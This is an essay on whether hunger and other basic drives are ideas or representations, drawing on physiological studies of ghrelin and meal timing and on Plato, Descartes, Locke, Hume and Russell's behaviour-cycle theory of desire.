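# Whether Hunger and Other Basic Drives Are Ideas or Representations, and Where Proto-Cognition Ends

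## Hunger, need and what it is for a state to be about something

Hunger is the state that moves an animal to look for food and eat it. Biologists study it as part of the system that keeps the body supplied with energy. Philosophers also ask whether hunger is about anything in the way that a belief or a plan is. The same question arises for thirst, aversion to a bad smell and other basic drives. The answer affects where one draws the line between creatures that think, in some minimal sense, and creatures that only react.

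We cannot tell just from watching a hungry dog whether a thought of food is guiding it. The dog gets up, noses round the kitchen, tips over the bin, and stops once it has eaten. Nearly everyone would say that it was after food. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses her remark to introduce theories on which wanting something is a disposition to act so as to get it. But a thing can reliably bring about a result without any thought of it. A thermostat keeps the heating on until the room is warm, and nobody supposes that it thinks about warmth. The dog may have some thought or image of food that guides its search, or it may have an internal state that keeps it moving and sniffing until food in the mouth and gut switches that state off.

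### Need, drive and feeling

The word "hunger" covers several things that usually occur together. A need is a condition, such as low energy reserves, that harms the organism if nothing corrects it, whether or not anything registers it. A drive is an internal state that arises with a need, or ahead of one, and pushes the organism towards behaviour that meets it. The third is the conscious feeling, which can include a hollow sensation in the stomach and a short temper. Below, "hunger" on its own means the drive to eat, and "felt hunger" means the conscious feeling.

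In the common-sense picture, these form a chain in which fuel runs low, the shortage sets off the drive, and the person feels it. Stevenson, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *The development of interoceptive hunger signals*, reject the idea that hunger sensations are "fuel gauges", mainly because the human body does not readily run out of fuel over hours, days or even weeks. Strubbe and Woods (2004), in *The Timing of Meals*, reviewed experiments on rats that always had food available and concluded that an acute energy deficit only rarely starts a meal. When a meal starts usually depends more on the time of day, the size of the previous meal and what the animal has learned about good times to eat.

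Blood measurements in people suggest the same thing. *Spontaneous 24-h ghrelin secretion pattern in fasting subjects* (2005) measured ghrelin, a stomach hormone that promotes eating, in blood taken every twenty minutes from six healthy volunteers during a 24-hour fast. Ghrelin rose around the volunteers' usual mealtimes and then fell, though nobody had eaten. The sample was very small and a hormone level is not hunger, but a signal that falls while the shortage of food grows is a poor measure of that shortage.

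Rats allow a better-controlled comparison. In *Effects of a fixed meal pattern on ghrelin secretion*, some rats had learned to eat their whole day's food within four hours. Their ghrelin rose steadily over the two hours before the food arrived, to a peak of more than 2,000 picograms per millilitre. Rats that normally ate whenever they liked showed no peak when the experimenters withheld food from them for an equal time. Both groups had gone without food for the same time, so the expected meal must account for the difference.

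Need also occurs without the drive to eat. Patients with cancer often lose the desire to eat, as *Early impairment of food intake in patients newly diagnosed with cancer* describes, and this loss contributes to malnutrition and to cachexia, a wasting of muscle and fat. These patients may be using more energy than they take in, yet they do not want to eat.

A hormone can produce the opposite case. *Ghrelin enhances appetite and increases food intake in humans* (2001) reports a double-blind trial in which nine healthy volunteers received intravenous ghrelin on one occasion and saline on another. All nine ate more from a free-choice buffet on ghrelin, and energy intake rose by an average of 28 per cent, though their reserves were presumably much the same on both visits. Seven cancer patients with appetite loss ate 31 per cent more on ghrelin, according to the *Report of a Joint Cancer Research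 UK/Medical Research Council workshop*, on a meeting held in 2003.

*From Belly to Brain*, a review of research on the ghrelin receptor, classes infusions in this range as well above natural levels and cites a study in which a dose nearer to the natural range had no effect on appetite. This is a problem for explaining what starts an ordinary meal. It hardly matters for separating drive from need, since even an unnatural dose shows that the drive can increase while the need stays the same.

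Felt hunger varies independently too. In a preliminary study, *How Experiences Affect Psychological Responses During Supervised Fasting*, novices rated their hunger 6.4 on average at the beginning of a complete fast, while people who had fasted before rated theirs 2.3. Hungry people also don't all feel the same sensations. Stevenson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 40 per cent of people reported no abdominal sensations before a meal. They also asked 111 students and each student's main caregiver which sensations they had when hungry. The answers within a pair correlated at 0.42 on average, compared with 0.34 for randomly matched pairs. The gap is small, and shared genes could explain some of it, but it fits their suggestion that children partly learn from their parents which sensations mean hunger.

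A drive can also go unnoticed. In *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire* (2023), Mohan Matthen imagines that he has had only coffee since seven in the morning and, at one o'clock, is so absorbed in a difficult paper that he is unaware of his hunger. He counts the hunger as real, though it has no effect on what he does. It is debatable whether he has a feeling he fails to notice or no feeling at all.

### Regulation that runs ahead of the need

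Hunger at mealtimes seems less odd given how bodies regulate themselves. The French physiologist Claude Bernard observed that organisms keep their internal conditions steady while conditions outside them change, and Walter Cannon later named this homeostasis. Its simplest form is feedback. When an animal's temperature drops below a set value, the drop triggers shivering, which warms the animal up again. But feedback acts only after something has gone wrong. Matthen contrasts it with "feed-forward", or anticipatory, regulation, as when an animal in cold air curls up before it has lost any heat.

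A body can shiver without the animal's doing anything, but it cannot eat that way, so energy regulation, unlike temperature regulation, has to work through motivation and action. Hormones carry some of the information used in this regulation. Fat tissue secretes leptin in proportion to the body's fat. On Strubbe and Woods's account, leptin changes the brain's sensitivity to the signals that end a meal, so it has more effect on how much an animal eats than on when it starts. Ghrelin rises before usual mealtimes and falls after eating, but it cannot be the whole mechanism of anticipation. *Food as circadian time cue for appetitive behavior* reviews experiments in which mice lacking ghrelin or its receptor still anticipated their meals, in some cases as well as normal mice did.

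An animal can anticipate meals using an internal clock, without foresight. Strubbe and Woods describe rats that lived in darkness except for two 40-minute pulses of light every 24 hours, which separated a "day" from an otherwise identical "night". For 36 days the experimenters gave food and water only during the "day", when rats normally eat little, and the rats shifted their eating to match. Once food was available round the clock again, the rats' general activity returned to its original timing at once, but they kept eating more than usual during the "day" for another six to ten days. Apparently a timer for feeding, separate from the one for activity, was still following the restricted feeding schedule. This timer prepared the rats for future meals, but the result can be explained without supposing that they had any thought of those meals.

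We can call the timer *wrong* about when food would come only if it represented something.

### Maps, lists and mistakes

In an organism, a representation is an internal state that stands for something and performs its function by doing so. Its content is what would make it correct or satisfied. For comparison, a street map is correct if the streets are laid out as it shows, and a shopping list is satisfied when the shopper has bought everything on it.

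If the map shows a bakery on a certain corner but the bakery closed years ago, the map is wrong on that point, and the remedy is to change the map. The situation that would make it right is its correctness condition, and philosophers call content of this kind descriptive, or indicative. If the list has "butter" on it and there is no butter in the basket, the list is unsatisfied rather than false, and the remedy is to get some butter. So the list has a satisfaction condition, and its content is directive, or imperative. The list example comes from *Intention* (1957), where Anscombe points out that a man who comes home with margarine does not put matters right by crossing out "butter" and writing "margarine", because the mistake is in what he did.

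The map with the vanished bakery is a case of misrepresentation, and the possibility of misrepresentation distinguishes representing something from merely correlating with it. Tree rings correlate with years. If a freak season gives a tree two rings in one year, the tree has made no error, though a forester who counts the rings may make one. A state can misrepresent only if there is something it is supposed to stand for, as distinct from whatever triggers it. The mapmaker's purposes settle what a map is supposed to stand for. No one designed a rat's internal states, so something else has to settle what they are supposed to stand for, and much of the philosophical dispute is about what that is.

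The volunteers given ghrelin show why the kind of content matters. If hunger has descriptive content, something like "energy is low", their extra hunger was false. If its content is directive, something like "eat", their extra hunger was not false, and they satisfied it at the buffet. If hunger has no content, the hormone simply pushed them towards the food. The 28 per cent increase fits all three readings. Kononova (2025), in *The Intentional Content of Homeostatic Drives*, groups hunger with thirst, itch, pain and similar states, and argues that neither purely indicative nor purely imperative content accounts for them. She also notes that some philosophers, including Colin McGinn, have denied that the sensation of pain is about anything.

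An experiment with a recorded stomach rumble comes closer to showing a plain mistake. In *Using a bodily illusion to examine the motivational basis of interoceptive hunger cues*, Stevenson, Martin-Rivera and colleagues (2025) showed 107 students pictures of food and household objects on the students' own computers, while playing the sound of a rumbling stomach, a clacking machine or nothing. With the food pictures, 62 per cent judged at least once that the rumble had not come from the computer. Among students who took the rumble to mean hunger, the 33 who tended to place it away from the computer wanted the food 0.43 points more on a seven-point scale than they did in silence. The 50 who tended to place it in the computer wanted the food 0.33 points less. How recently the students had eaten did not significantly affect the link between where they placed the sound and how much they wanted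 the food.

The finding is correlational, and the upper end of the rating scale read "from me or environment", so it did not separate the students' own stomachs from their surroundings. But even if a student did take the noise for her own stomach, she was wrong about where a sound came from. It does not follow that her *hunger* was wrong about anything, because a mistaken perception can strengthen a drive that has no content of its own.

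### Two senses of "idea"

The older question is whether hunger is an idea. Early modern philosophers often used "idea" for whatever the mind is occupied with when it thinks or feels. In that sense, hunger is an idea if it is felt, and a drive that never reaches consciousness is not. In a narrower sense, an idea is a thought of some object, so hunger counts as one only if the hungry creature is thinking of food. A pang in the stomach doesn't show that. A representation need not be an idea in either sense, since a brain state might stand for low blood sugar without the animal thinking or feeling anything.

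In *Ghrelin stimulates appetite, imagination of food, GH, ACTH, and cortisol* (2005), Schmid, Held and colleagues gave nine young adults a single injection of ghrelin. Appetite rose in eight of them, and seven reported a vivid image of their preferred meal. Those images are ideas of food in the narrow sense, if anything is. But at least one person had a stronger appetite and reported no image, and in the others the image may have been an effect of hunger rather than part of it. The participants were also adults, with years of experience of food to draw on.

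### Four cases

It helps to have some examples in which the need, the drive and the thought of food do not all arrive together.

The simplest case is a bacterium in a sugar gradient. *Escherichia coli* swims in fairly straight runs, broken by tumbles that turn it in a more or less random direction. Its receptors and the chemistry behind them in effect compare the present sugar concentration with that of a few seconds earlier, and the cell tumbles less often when the concentration is rising. Runs towards the sugar therefore last longer than runs away from it, and the cell drifts up the gradient. It has no neurons. It also swims towards some sugar-like molecules that it cannot use as fuel. One could call that a mistake about food, or one could say only that the receptors bind whatever fits them.

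A newborn baby searching for the breast is a harder case. *An implementation algorithm to improve skin‐to‐skin practice in the first hour after birth* lists nine stages that babies go through when they lie undisturbed against the mother's skin, including crawling towards the nipple, licking around it and finally suckling. *Effects of mother-infant skin-to-skin contact on severe latch-on problems in older infants* reports that rooting, in which the baby turns and opens its mouth to take the breast, becomes more distinct during this first hour. Rooting is apparently more than a response to any touch on the face. Rochat and Hespos watched five newborns and eleven four-week-olds, and argue in *Differential rooting response by neonates* that newborns tell an experimenter's finger on the cheek from their own hand.

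Yet the baby has never fed, so if it has the breast or milk in mind, the thought did not come from an earlier meal. Young rats show that an animal may have to learn to seek what it needs. *The Acquisition of an Appetite* reports that weanling rats did not look for water when dehydrated, although their bodies are sensitive to dehydration from soon after birth. Experiencing water while dehydrated just once could be enough to teach them to look for it.

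The third case is an adult rat that presses a lever for food pellets. Rats did not evolve to press levers, so the behaviour is learned, but hunger still affects it. *Ghrelin's effects on food motivation in rats are not limited to palatable foods* reports that ghrelin increases rats' food-motivated behaviour for sucrose pellets. The rat may press because it expects a pellet and wants one. Alternatively, past rewards may have built a habit, so that a hungry rat presses when it encounters a lever, without expecting or wanting a pellet. An observer cannot tell which explanation is right just by counting the presses.

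Last, a woman who has just finished a large lunch goes to the supermarket to buy fish for tomorrow's dinner. She is not short of energy, she has no drive to eat, and the fish counter may even put her off a little. She is still thinking about food, down to the kind of fish and the number of guests. She can be wrong about the facts, for example if she believes there is rice at home when there is none. She can also fail to do what she intended and come back with chicken.

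## Whether hunger is an idea: Plato, Descartes, Locke and Hume

Plato argues in *Philebus*, a dialogue of the fourth century BC, that no creature can be hungry or thirsty without a memory of being filled. If he is right, a hungry dog must have something in mind. Descartes, Locke and Hume each weakened this link between hunger and the thought of what would satisfy it, and Hume seems to have removed it entirely.

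### Plato: no thirst without memory

In the dialogue, Socrates questions a younger man, Protarchus. They discuss thirst, but they have already agreed that hunger is the same kind of desire.

1. A thirsty person is empty.
2. Thirst is a desire, and it is a desire to be filled with drink.
3. So the thirsty person desires the opposite of his present condition.
4. Whoever desires desires something, so some part of the thirsty person must be in touch with being filled.
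5. That part cannot be the body, because the body is empty.
6. So it must be the soul, and the soul can do it only through memory.

In the translation on Perseus, Socrates "denies utterly that the body hungers or thirsts". He holds that the body only becomes empty and that desire belongs to the soul. He says this of every living being, so it covers dogs as well as people.

The fourth step is the doubtful one. Someone who desires desires something, but Socrates also claims, without argument, that part of the person must already grasp that thing. A cistern with a float valve refills itself whenever the water level drops, and no part of it has any grasp of being full. Plato could reply that a cistern desires nothing. That is surely right, but he would then need a way to distinguish an animal that desires to be filled from one that simply keeps drinking until it is full. The second step doesn't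 provide one, because it assumes that thirst is a desire.

Socrates himself raises an awkward case just before the fourth step. He asks how someone who is empty for the first time could be in touch with filling, either by perception or by memory, when he is not being filled now and never has been. Protarchus says that he could not. Yet a few lines later they agree that the thirsty person is in touch with filling through memory. Since Socrates has defined memory as the preservation of perception, a baby that is thirsty for the first time seems to have no filling to remember.

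Iwata (2018), in *Plato's Recollection Argument in the Philebus*, reports that most scholars take Socrates to mean that a baby hungry for the first time has no desire yet. On this reading, it can desire only once it has been fed and remembers enjoying the milk. Others think that the baby remembers being full before it first became hungry. Iwata rejects both readings and argues that Plato credits the baby with an innate memory of being filled.

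Against the majority, Iwata points out that Socrates has just said that whoever is being emptied desires to be filled, which would be careless if newborns were an exception. In the *Laws*, Plato also has a speaker say that all animals desire food and drink as soon as they are born. And a baby with no appetite would not try to suck, so it would never get the first meal from which it is supposed to learn. The idea that the baby remembers its earlier fullness fails because the baby never perceived that fullness. In Plato's theory, we perceive a bodily change only when it reaches the soul, and a body that stays full undergoes no such change.

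An innate memory seems open to the same objection, since it too must preserve some perception. Iwata finds this perception in the *Timaeus*, where Plato describes how the gods made human beings. As soon as the gods join a soul to a body, nourishment streams violently in and out, and the soul feels its first pains and pleasures, well before a baby first drinks. This may well be what Plato had in mind. But for a reader who does not accept the creation story, an innate memory of filling is hard to distinguish from an inborn tendency to seek food.

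The practical objection is better as a point about Plato than about babies. A newborn roots and sucks before its first feed, and a drive could make it do so without any desire in Plato's sense. The weanling rats give the majority reading some support, since they had to learn to look for water. Experience seems necessary for only some of what thirsty and hungry animals do, which is less than Plato's argument requires.

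In the *Republic* (437d–439b), Plato gives thirst a plainer object. Thirst in itself is for drink, not for hot or cold drink, or for a lot or a little. If a thirsty man wants something cold, that is because he is also hot. Socrates warns his companions not to be misled by the objection that thirst must be for *good* drink because everybody desires good things. He needs this point to divide the soul into parts. Some people are thirsty yet refuse to drink, and he explains this by saying that thirst pulls them toward drinking while reasoning holds them back. If thirst already included the opinion that drinking would be good, the refusal might be only a change of opinion.

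In the *Republic*, thirst is a desire for drink, but it includes no opinion about drink. The *Philebus* gives thirst a slightly different object, which is being filled. A dehydrated patient on a drip is filled without drinking, and might still ask for a glass of water.

### Descartes: a twitching in the stomach

Descartes, in *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), treats hunger and the thought of food as two separate things. In the Sixth Meditation he asks why "this indescribable twitching of the stomach, which I call hunger" should make him think of eating. He finds no affinity between the twitching and the desire for food, and can say only that nature taught him to go from one to the other. On this account hunger comes first and the thought of food follows, through a connection that might have been different, whereas Plato held that being hungry already meant having the filling in mind.

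Descartes places felt hunger in the mind. He argues that if he were in his body merely as a pilot is in a ship, he would clearly understand that it needed food, as a pilot sees a broken plank, but he would not feel hungry. Instead, he has sensations of hunger and thirst, which he calls "confused modes of thinking" and attributes to the close union of mind and body. This makes felt hunger an idea in the broad early modern sense.

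Descartes treats the *movements* of a thirsty body separately, using the example of dropsy, a disease in which fluid builds up in the body. The patient's throat is dry although drinking will make the illness worse. Descartes says that a body built like ours but with no mind would make the same movements towards drink, and he doesn't think it would be making a mistake. A badly made clock obeys the laws of nature as exactly as a good one, and we call it wrong only by comparing it with what its maker wanted. But in a living person, who also has a mind, he calls thirst in dropsy "really an error of nature".

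This was a religious problem for Descartes, because a good God should not have given us senses that deceive us. He answered that each movement in the brain can produce only one sensation in the mind, and that God has matched each movement with the sensation most useful to a healthy body. A dry throat usually means that the body needs water, so he thought it better for thirst to mislead the few people who have dropsy than to mislead everyone else.

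If thirst represents the body as lacking water, then it misrepresents the body in dropsy. *Cartesian Imperativism* (Gottlieb and Parvizian, 2017) attributes roughly this view to Alison Simmons, who held in 1999 that thirst represents dehydration and hunger represents malnutrition. Raffaella De Rosa objected that matter, as Descartes conceives it, has only geometrical properties such as size, shape and location, so it has no property of dehydration for thirst to represent. She proposed that sensations represent the geometrical properties, but obscurely. Simmons later conceded the objection and suggested instead that the mind projects the pleasantness or unpleasantness of its sensations onto bodies.

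Gottlieb and Parvizian think that thirst and hunger are commands, "Drink!" and "Eat!", and so have satisfaction conditions like those of a shopping list. They argue that an obscure impression of the shape of one's stomach would not move anybody to eat, whereas Descartes says that we have the best possible sensations for preserving health. They borrow a further argument from Colin Klein, who defends a command theory of pain and hunger today. If I see something brown, my response should depend on whether it is a grizzly bear or a friendly labrador, so it is best for sight to inform me and leave the response open. When I am thirsty, I should nearly always drink, so the sensation can simply order me to do so. They also note that Descartes's Latin verb for what hunger does is *admonere*, to warn or advise, and that he rarely if ever says that hunger represents anything.

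The verb proves little, because one can warn somebody of ice on the steps by telling them that it is there. The passage on thirst that they quote at length is awkward for them, because in it Descartes says that the most useful thing for us to *know* is that we need drink to stay healthy. That we need drink is a fact, and a sensation that lets us know it looks like a report. They can explain how a command might deceive, since thirst in dropsy feels exactly like healthy thirst and obeying it does harm. They also say that we can infer from the command to drink that water is good for us, without the sensation itself reporting it.

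Gottlieb and Parvizian favor the view that hunger only commands, but they leave room for a mixed view on which it both commands and describes. They admit that the texts alone will not settle the matter. The mixed view fits Descartes's words better. Everyone in this dispute assumes that hunger has content. An older tradition of interpretation denies this and treats Cartesian sensations as mere effects of bodies on the mind, which are not about anything.

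### Locke: a feeling that is an idea and a tendency that is not

Locke wanted to show that nobody is born with knowledge, so he had to account for a newborn's hunger. In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume I*, he holds that wherever there is perception there is some idea in the mind, which makes felt hunger an idea. He allows that newborns may bring with them "some faint ideas of hunger, and thirst, and warmth", which they felt in the womb. Later he guesses that hunger and warmth are among the first ideas anyone has, but concedes that such things are hard to examine.

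He thinks these ideas come from the condition of the unborn child's body, just as later ideas come from the senses, and differ only in coming sooner. He doesn't count them as innate, because an innate principle would have to be in the mind from the start, without anything happening to the body to put it there.

Since an idea must be in the mind's view, hunger that escapes notice is not one. Locke describes a man so intent on his thoughts that he does not notice a sound striking his ear, and says that no idea of the sound arises. By that standard Matthen, absorbed in his difficult paper, had no idea of hunger until he looked up. But an oyster might have an idea of hunger, since Locke believed that all animals have some perception, however dull. He believed that plants have none, even those that move when touched.

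Locke also holds that people have an innate desire for happiness and aversion to misery, and that from the very first some things are welcome to them and others are not. But he classes these as "inclinations of the appetite" and denies that they are truths stamped on the understanding. This is consistent with what he says about the womb, because the feeling of hunger is an idea the child acquires, while its inborn pull towards what is good for it is not an idea.

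None of this requires a newborn to think of milk. Aversion can be just as simple. Locke mentions a child who can tell that a nipple rubbed with wormwood, a bitter herb, tastes different than before, without knowing the principle that the same thing cannot both be and not be.

Locke argues that the moral rule "Parents, preserve and cherish your children" cannot be an innate truth, because it is a command and so "not capable of truth or falsehood". It could be restated as the claim that parents have a *duty* to preserve their children, which can be true or false, but nobody can understand that claim without ideas of duty, law and a lawmaker. Locke does not apply this reasoning to hunger, but it leaves room for a baby's hunger to be a command while counting against its being a truth. Hunger that amounts to "eat" is neither true nor false. For it to amount to "my body needs food", the baby would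 already need some idea of its body and of what a body needs, which Locke would hardly have granted a newborn.

In *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a dialogue that answers Locke's book chapter by chapter, Leibniz argued that Locke divided inclinations from truths too sharply. When the understanding expresses an inclination, he replied, the inclination becomes a practical truth, and if the inclination is innate, so is the truth. His example is the principle that we should pursue joy and avoid sorrow. In his view, people know this by instinct, through a confused inner experience, rather than by pure reason, which he calls the natural light. He thought they also reason correctly by instinct before they learn the rules of logic.

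This reply depends on Leibniz's wider view that whatever is in the soul also has some expression in the understanding, even if we never think of it distinctly. Without that view, the reply is not very persuasive, because an observer can describe a baby's rooting as "look for milk" without showing that the baby has any such precept.

A speaker in the *New Essays* reports that Locke defines desire as the uneasiness a man feels at the absence of something whose present enjoyment carries the idea of delight with it. By this definition, a baby that has never fed can feel hungry and uneasy without desiring milk, because it has no idea of the delight of drinking it.

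Locke also thought that the uneasiness must be what moves us, because an absent good cannot cause anything. The short essay *Uneasiness and Desire in Locke* (2014) objects that he confuses a desire with its content, since the desire can be present and act as a cause even when the good is absent. The same point applies to Plato's fourth step. A thirsty man whose body is empty does not need any of the filling to be present in him, only a present state directed at it. Showing that this state must be a memory would take a further argument.

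### Hume: no reference to any other object

Hume used "idea" more narrowly. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (Merivale and Millican's online edition), he divides everything that comes before the mind into impressions, the stronger perceptions, and ideas, "the fainter perceptions, or the copies of these in the memory and imagination". Sensations and passions are impressions, so felt hunger is by definition not an idea, though the memory of having been hungry is one.

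Hume goes further when he argues that reason and passion cannot really conflict. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he calls a passion an "original existence" that "contains not any representative quality, which renders it a copy" of anything else. He holds that only something false can conflict with reason, and that an idea is false when it does not agree with the thing it represents. A passion is not a copy of anything, so it cannot be false or contrary to reason. He adds that when he is angry, he no more has a "reference to any other object" than when he is thirsty, ill or over five feet tall.

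Even if Hume is right that thirst is neither true nor false, it could still have an object. The shopping list and Locke's command to parents are neither true nor false, but the list is about butter and the command is about the parents' children. Hume can infer "no reference" from "not a copy" only if a state must copy something to refer to it, and the list and the command are both counterexamples to that.

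Hume himself often writes as if passions had objects. A few pages before the thirst example, he says that the constant object of hatred or anger is a person or other creature with thought and consciousness. A few paragraphs after it, he describes wanting a fruit because he believes it tastes excellent, and says the longing stops once someone convinces him he is mistaken.

One can defend Hume by saying that the object belongs to the thought that goes with the passion. On that view, the longing is a bare feeling, while the opinion that the fruit is delicious is about the fruit and can be false. Hume does say that, strictly speaking, only the judgment is unreasonable in such cases, never the passion.

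This defence works better for hunger than for anger. A man who learns that the loaf in the shop window is made of plaster stops wanting *that loaf*, but he is just as hungry. His hunger did not depend on the loaf or on any opinion about it. If he is angry about an insult and finds out that nobody insulted him, his anger usually goes, and it is hard to say what the anger was apart from the thought of the person he believed had insulted him.

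Even so, Hume's comparison of thirst to being more than five feet tall is a poor one. Height doesn't make anyone do anything, and nothing counts as satisfying it, whereas thirst makes people seek drink and stops when they have drunk. This is compatible with Plato's view in the *Republic* that thirst is for drink in general, but also with thirst being a feeling that merely happens to stop when people drink. Hume has not shown that hunger and thirst lack objects, and his critics do not show that they have them just by listing the things hungry and thirsty people seek.

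Hume thinks most desires start from the prospect of pleasure or pain. I want a peach because I think of how it will taste. Hunger is one of the exceptions. It comes from an instinct that he calls "perfectly unaccountable", and passions of this sort "produce good and evil, and proceed not from them", where good and evil mean pleasure and pain. Eating is pleasant to a man and going without is painful because he is already hungry, and he need not have thought of the pleasure first.

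If that is right, Plato's baby is no longer a problem. It can be hungry without remembering being filled, because its hunger comes before any pleasure in milk and does not depend on knowing about it. The weanling rats show only that instinct alone may not tell an animal where to go.

But an instinctive passion can still have an object. Hume lists hunger in the same sentence as the desires that our enemies suffer and that our friends be happy. Those desires are clearly for something, and nobody could have them without some thought of an enemy or a friend. So when Hume calls hunger an instinct, he describes its origin and leaves open whether it is about food.

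### Where they really disagree

Locke calls felt hunger an idea, and by Hume's definitions it is not one, but they differ only in how they use the word. Locke uses "idea" for whatever the mind perceives, while Hume reserves it for the faint copies of impressions. They could agree on every fact about a hungry baby and still disagree about whether to call its hunger an idea.

Plato disagrees with Descartes, Locke and Hume about whether hunger requires a thought of what would satisfy it, and not only about the word "idea". He holds that nobody can hunger without some grasp of being filled, so if an idea is a thought of an object, hunger requires one. Descartes allows that hunger brings food to mind, but he makes the thought a consequence of the feeling. For Locke and Hume, the feeling can occur without any thought of food. A drive that is not felt is not an idea in Locke's or Hume's sense. The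 dropsical body that Descartes imagined without a mind would have no ideas but would still drink.

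## Drives without ideas: Russell's account and its critics

In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Bertrand Russell argues that a hungry animal can look for food, find it and eat it without ever having food in mind. His third lecture, on desire, begins with the view he wants to replace. On that view, desire starts with imagining something, and the discomfort of wanting it and the efforts to get it come afterwards. Someone who hopes for rain and someone who expects it would both have an image of rain and differ only in their feeling towards it.

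Russell calls this view common sense. Najjar, in *Russell's criticisms of "the common-sense view of desire"*, reports that Anthony Kenny attributed it to Hume, while David Pears thought it was the view Russell himself held in 1918. Najjar rejects both readings and thinks that Russell either had the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong in mind or was attacking a straw man. Russell and Hume are close on hunger, at least, since both trace it to instinct.

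### Behaviour-cycles

Russell describes what an observer can see. A hungry animal is restless. It goes to places where there is often food, it sniffs and peers about, and when it detects food it hurries over and eats. Then it may well go to sleep. He proposes to use the word "hunger" for this pattern of behaviour, and not for a state of mind that nobody can observe. He generalises from it in three definitions:

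- A *behaviour-cycle* is a series of voluntary or reflex movements that tends to cause a certain result and continues until it does, unless death, an accident or another behaviour-cycle interrupts it.
- The *purpose* of a behaviour-cycle is the result that ends it, normally with a period of quiet.
- An animal *desires* that purpose for as long as the cycle is going on.

By these definitions, the dog that tipped over the kitchen bin desired to eat, because eating ended its search. Its desire had an object even if nothing in the dog stood for food. But the desire got its object from how the search ended, and the search had not ended when the dog got up.

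Russell sees that the definitions might apply to too many things. Water in a river keeps moving until it reaches the sea, or a hollow it could leave only by going uphill, so one might say the river desires the sea. Russell replies that we do not say so because the laws of physics explain how water moves. He then admits that physics and chemistry might one day explain how animals move too, and that we might then stop attributing desires to them. The difference between an animal and a river would then depend on how much we know. Baumann, in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback* (2020), notices the same weakness and asks what would distinguish a behaviour-cycle from the working of a thermostat.

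The other awkward case is an animal that falls off a cliff. It struggles in the air, hits the ground and lies still, as if hitting the ground had been its purpose. Russell excludes this case because the fall is obviously mechanical, and because animals that survive a fall tend not to repeat it. Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, finds neither reason good enough. A bungee jumper falls as mechanically as a dead body would, but jumps on purpose. An injured animal may get up and fall over several times, and an observer who is not allowed to consider its intentions could count every fall as a success.

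In his summary at the end of the lecture, Russell adds that the special properties of nervous tissue must play a part in causing the movements. This rules out rivers, thermostats and *E. coli*. But he does not explain what about nerves turns a series of movements into a desire, so he gets the answer he wants without giving a reason for it.

### A push, not a pull

Russell denies that the idea of food sets the dog going, though this is a natural explanation of why it keeps going until it gets food. His main argument is about birds. They mate, build a nest, lay eggs, sit on them and feed the young, and he counts all of this as one behaviour-cycle. A bird doing this for the first time cannot foresee how it will end, so something other than foresight must prompt each step. Russell concludes that the bird builds because it has an impulse to build.

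This is a good argument about animals that have never reached the end of the cycle, such as a newborn rooting for its first feed, but it is much weaker for a dog that has eaten many times. Even the young bird might have some idea of the next step, such as a twig in its proper place, without having any idea of chicks.

Russell first concludes only that looking for food is not sufficient evidence that an animal has the thought of food, which seems right. A few paragraphs later, he makes a much stronger claim, that hungry animals in cages seem "mistakenly" to have had the food in mind throughout. His main support between the two is the example of people who eat while talking or reading, without being conscious of it, and stop when they are full. But someone who eats while reading still gets her fork to the potatoes, so presumably something in her keeps track of where they are. The example shows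 only that she can eat without paying attention to it, so eating may still require representation.

On Russell's account, discomfort drives the hungry animal. He says that the basic element in desire "seems to be a push, not a pull". He defines discomfort by its effects, as the property a sensation has when it causes movements that tend to end that sensation. Pleasant sensations cause no movement, or only movement that prolongs them. Russell leaves open whether discomfort also has a quality of its own. Discomfort therefore causes movement by definition, but experiments would have to show whether an unpleasant feeling is what makes hungry animals move.

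For Russell, only conscious desire involves belief. He defines it as a desire accompanied by a true belief about what will end the discomfort, so a newborn's hunger is unconscious however much it hurts, because the baby has no belief about milk. Adults have to learn what their desires are for, and they can get it wrong. Russell thinks mistakes about hunger are rare, because everyone has had so much practice at ending it, and mistakes about sexual desire are common in people with little experience.

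A mistaken belief can also create a new desire. In Russell's example, a jilted lover wants revenge but is too proud to admit it, and decides that he wants to travel round the world. This belief gives him a real desire to travel, but he finds the East disappointing because the trip does not satisfy his desire for revenge.

The woman who buys fish after a large lunch is harder for Russell to explain, because she has no discomfort that eating would end. He could say that the thought of guests and an empty refrigerator makes her uneasy, since he allows a belief or an image to start a behaviour-cycle. But then a thought starts her behaviour, so his account may be right about the newborn and still need ideas to explain her.

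### The punch in the stomach

Wittgenstein objected to this kind of theory with an example. If I want to eat an apple and someone punches me in the stomach so that I lose my appetite, the theory implies that I wanted the punch, because the punch ended my wanting. Griffin, who quotes the remark from Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Remarks*, points out that Russell had used much the same argument in 1913 against William James's theory of knowledge. In Russell's example, a man sets out to look for his dog in the next street and falls into a coal-cellar, where the dog has also fallen. He has found the dog, but nobody would say that he knew where it was.

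Russell would presumably have replied that the punch was an accident, which interrupted the behaviour-cycle without completing it. But we need to know what the cycle was for before we can tell an interruption from a completion. In Griffin's example, a person goes to the fruit bowl for a banana, finds none left, and eats an apple. Until the last moment he moves exactly like someone who wanted an apple all along. We say that he settled for the apple because we already know he wanted a banana, but Russell wanted to infer the desire from the movements.

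Russell's account could naturally be repaired by saying that an animal wants what *normally* ends its behaviour. A search for apples often ends with an apple and hardly ever with a punch. Griffin replies that we cannot count how often searches for apples succeed until we have picked them out from everything else people do, and the theory was supposed to tell us how to pick them out. This objection seems less damaging for hunger than for the desire for an apple. An experimenter can identify hungry rats by how long they have gone without food, and then watch what usually makes them stop searching.

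But "normally" has to mean something like "when things go as they should", not just "usually". Griffin describes a police force so incompetent that most criminals get away. If its purpose were whatever its efforts usually lead to, it would be trying to let them escape. Likewise, a predator that failed in most of its hunts would be hunting in order to go without food. And if hunger *should* lead to eating, then something would satisfy it even when it fails, as with a shopping list, which already looks like directive content.

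Appealing to evolution also means giving up Russell's claim that behaviour alone determines what an animal wants. If hunger exists because it got the animal's ancestors fed, then its function is to make the animal eat, even though a punch could also take away its appetite. This account works for a newborn and for a predator that often fails to catch prey, and it does not require either of them to think of food. But two animals could behave alike and have different evolutionary histories, so on this account they could want different things.

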